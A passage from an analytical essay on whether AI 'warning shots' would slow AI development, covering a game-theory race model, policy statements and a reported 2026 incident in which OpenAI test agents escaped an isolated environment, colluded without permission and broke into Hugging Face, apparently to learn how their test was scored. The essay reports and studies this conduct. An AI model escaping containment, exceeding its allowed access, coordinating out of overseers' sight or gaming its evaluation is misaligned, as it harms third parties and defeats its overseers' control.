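- timely: it comes while people can still prevent the larger danger;
- visceral: it makes a strong impression;
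- sudden: it happens too quickly for people to get used to it;
- unexpected: it surprises people enough to change their minds;
- attributed: people see AI as the cause;
- backlash: it turns people against further AI development;
- response available: a suitable policy is ready and has well-placed advocates.

The researchers doubt that the most discussed scenarios would meet all of these conditions. Investigators might never establish that AI had helped to cause a pandemic, and governments might pay for more AI to develop vaccines. If military AI succeeded, other armies would want it. After an attack on a power grid, companies could offer AI as the best defence. But the researchers count a response as effective only if it restrains AI development enough to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller could reasonably count better security or compulsory audits as a success.

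*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence that had escaped human control would not make a clumsy mistake that let people stop it, so any disaster that people survived would probably come from a weaker system. People could then draw the wrong lesson, for example by blaming the terrorist who had used the system or by concluding that AI needed to be smarter. The article gives the example of COVID-19, after which governments did not ban the riskiest research on viruses, although nobody had ruled out a laboratory leak.

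They also use the invasion of Iraq to show how a shock can lead to drastic action against the wrong target. Some American officials had already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government, and the attacks of 11 September gave them an opportunity. If shocks tend to advance plans that already exist, people who want a particular response to an AI disaster should prepare it beforehand. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work if governments decide to.

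The claim that only weak systems give warnings is less certain. It assumes that AI would go quickly from containable to unstoppable. If the change were gradual, accidents with one generation of models would reveal a good deal about the next. But people might also get used to the accidents, as NASA's engineers got used to damaged O-rings.

### A race in which greater danger does not slow anyone down

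Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that a warning shot alone would not slow a race to build AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Two competitors each decide whether to deploy such a system first. Let V be the value of winning, I the investment, π the chance that the system is safe, and D the damage to each side if it is not. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

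- for going first, πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- for going second, −(1 − π)D.

The expected damage is the same whether a competitor goes first or second, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Suppose the investment is 1 unit, the chance of safety is 80 per cent and the damage would be 100 units. Going first is better than going second if the prize is worth more than 1.25 units, but it has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 26.25 units. If the prize is worth between 1.25 and 26.25 units, both sides race even though they expect to lose by it. If a warning shot convinced them that the damage would be 200 units, the prize needed for a positive expected value would rise to 51.25 units, but they would still race for any prize above 1.25 units.

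A warning shot could even speed up the race. If it convinces a company that an unsafe system would do more damage than the company had thought, and the company believes its own system is safer than its rival's, it has more reason to go first.

Tan's result depends on the assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything, that a disaster hurts both sides equally, and that if one side holds back, the other will deploy anyway. If there is even a small chance of mutual restraint, the size of the danger matters again. Suppose holding back gives a 10 per cent chance that the rival will hold back too, leaving both sides with nothing gained or lost. Going first is then better only if the prize is worth more than 3.75 units, or 6.25 if the damage doubles. In a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses and which starts before the race has begun, cooperation can be stable if the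 danger is great enough.

A warning shot might therefore slow a race by making each competitor more confident that the others would stop too. Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it led governments to make developers liable for unsafe systems or to share the winnings. Full liability would have to equal twice the damage to each side, and no company could pay that if the damage were global. But Tan thinks a smaller amount would still discourage unsafe deployment.

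### Doubts about the warnings themselves

Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that people panicked about the July intrusion because they accepted the AI industry's account of how powerful its agents are. Higgins thinks the agents took a logical route to an outside server after OpenAI failed to restrict them properly. Bolt (2026), in *Even After an AI Cyberattack...*, reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks existing cybersecurity laws are probably enough to deal with such incidents.

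AI companies can benefit when people believe their products are dangerously capable, and some past warnings now look excessive. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But Delangue also has an interest, because new rules could restrict the freely shared models on his platform.

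A motive to exaggerate does not make a warning false, so it is more useful to check whether people with opposing interests agree on the facts. OpenAI, Hugging Face and California's attorney general all say the agents broke into the platform, though they disagree about who is to blame and what should follow. Higgins's claim that OpenAI did not contain the agents properly resembles California's case against the company. Poor containment would make the intrusion weaker evidence that nobody can control AI and stronger evidence that a leading developer was not controlling it.

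### From the statements of 2023 to the July intrusion

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Tens of thousands of people signed, but the leading companies did not pause. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. That November, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England issued a non-binding declaration, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes.

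These statements gave only strategic warning. Governments responded mostly by learning more about the danger, which took few resources and left their options open. The companies' leaders endorsed the warning and kept building, as Tan's model would predict. Someone who thought the leaders were exaggerating the danger would have predicted the same, so their behaviour in 2023 doesn't show which view is right.

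A more specific warning came before the 2026 intrusion. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees emailed executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. In their emails, the employees did not predict an attack on another company, and a large company may receive many complaints that come to nothing. But the executives could have improved monitoring without knowing what would go wrong. If the newspaper's account is right, this was a Type B failure.

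In July, agents being tested on their cyber abilities escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face reported that the agents had gained access to five customer datasets.

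### What followed the intrusion

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the intrusion |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask for ways to slow AI development |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic; two members of Congress propose a ban on superintelligence; California begins an investigation |
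| 29 September | AI companies sign the White House accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay; OpenAI proposes limits on AI |

The order of events does not show that the intrusion caused the rest. The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It says competitive pressure keeps companies and countries from slowing down alone. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the statement a week after OpenAI's disclosure. But the statement does not mention the intrusion, and its organisers may have been collecting signatures before the disclosure.

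Coxon, a researcher, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged afterwards. A named person's resignation may be easier to understand than an intrusion into a company few people have heard of. But by September the intrusion had also been in the news for two months, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two events.

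Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban that would outlaw superintelligence and AI systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. By November, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says AI did not seem to decide votes in the midterm elections, outside some local races and ballot measures. However, campaign groups that favoured safety rules did well, and those the AI industry backed did poorly. Transformer thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it.

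California's lawsuit is the most direct response to the intrusion. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out of their test environment. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

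The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be only $400,000. The state's other demands could matter much more, because it also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them.

Judged by the eight conditions, the intrusion was sudden and people attributed it to AI. It surprised much of the public, though METR had already documented dozens of incidents at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It was not very visceral, since nobody was hurt. There was some backlash, but nobody had a response ready that could slow every leading developer at once. Whether the warning was timely depends on how soon more dangerous systems arrive.

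### The training delay and the proposed limits

By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced model and announced that it would not release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese account of The New York Times' reporting. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Anthropic went further in one respect by delaying a training run that had not begun. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would put off pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The delay was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment, or how well a model's aims match what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general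 release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect is small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and the delay does not stop its competitors. But the estimate covers only timing, and six weeks of security work could make the next model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date.

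On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The limits would be shared, unlike the thresholds each company sets in its own safety framework.

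Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to cooperate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Relying on it could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour and can add abilities that perplexity would not detect. Malawi's drought insurance failed because its model similarly did not track the harm it was supposed to cover. With AI, the companies being measured would also have an incentive to exploit the gap between perplexity and capability.

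Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested the measure. He and Kaplan had both signed *Pacing the Frontier* four months earlier, and their exchange is an early attempt to build the kind of tool the statement asked for. Such a tool could make each company more confident that the others would slow down too, a factor Tan's model leaves out. But as of early December, the companies had not agreed on a measure or a limit.

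### What the earlier explanations predict

| Explanation | Prediction for AI | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Settled beliefs | Developers who think their models are under control will explain away signs that they are not | Partly supports it |
| False alarms | Repeated warnings without a catastrophe will make people stop listening | Mostly against it among the public |
| Incentives | Companies will choose responses that do little harm to their business | Largely supports it |
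| Harm to others | Those who would suffer little from a disaster will need stronger evidence before acting | Hardly tested |

The evidence about what staff believed comes mainly from California's unproven claim that OpenAI ignored signs of escape. If the claim is right, staff may have found an innocent explanation for each sign, as Israeli officers did on the night before the Hamas attack, or they may have noticed the danger and kept going. The executives' reported reply to the two employees was about the release schedule and did not dispute the danger, so it fits an explanation based on incentives better than one based on mistaken beliefs.

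Public attention to AI risk had risen by 2026, although the cry-wolf effect should have reduced it after years of warnings without a catastrophe. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the warnings came with new incidents and much more capable models, unlike a siren that sounds the same every time. Inside companies, dozens of contained incidents may still have made loss of control seem routine.

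Incentives explain the most about these responses. OpenAI reportedly put its release dates ahead of its employees' concerns, and most of the safeguards it promised came after the intrusion. People who give warnings may also face pressure. Three former employees say OpenAI fired them in the autumn for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The delays at both companies are evidence against the simplest version of the incentives explanation, that a company never gives up revenue for safety. But a short delay may cost less than a lawsuit or a strict new law, so the delays could also be self-interested.

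The July intrusion was too small to test how companies and governments respond when AI puts many other people in danger. Foreign governments' responses would be a better test than California's, because California's attorney general answers to people OpenAI might harm. If the explanation from Rwanda applies, a government that benefits from its AI industry will respond more slowly to dangers that fall mainly on other countries. It should be more receptive to warnings of a global catastrophe, which would threaten its own citizens too, unless it believes that a rival will cause the catastrophe anyway.

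### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so analysts can't calculate how often warnings of one are right. By contrast, they can compare a storm or an army's movements with hundreds of earlier ones. At Pinatubo, sceptics changed their minds after watching a film of what eruptions do. People warning about AI have only small incidents, laboratory tests and arguments, which leaves more room for reasonable disagreement.

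Halting AI development would require many companies and governments to act at once, since none can do it alone. Famine relief also involved many governments, but each donation fed people even if other donors gave nothing, whereas a pause by one AI company may achieve little if its rivals continue.

Ignoring a flood warning saves money but seldom earns any, whereas continuing to develop AI brings in revenue and could also bring the public better medicines and other benefits. Under the cost-loss rule, losing those benefits is part of the cost of stopping, so over-reaction is a more serious concern with AI warnings than with flood warnings.

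Some researchers also believe that humanity may have only one chance to get the most advanced AI right. If so, governments cannot learn from repeated disasters, as Bangladesh did by building more shelters after each deadly cyclone. The cost-loss rule is also hard to use here. If a catastrophe would be 100,000 times as bad as the cost of preventing it, prevention is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe exceeds 0.001 per cent, and nobody can tell whether it does. People who expect AI failures to be gradual and correctable reject the premise that there is only one chance, and they do not think the size of the possible loss settles the matter.

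Near misses are useful on either view, because they provide experience without a catastrophe. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the underlying causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Outsiders can learn only from the incidents they hear about, and before California's investigation OpenAI had disclosed about a third of the incidents it later acknowledged.
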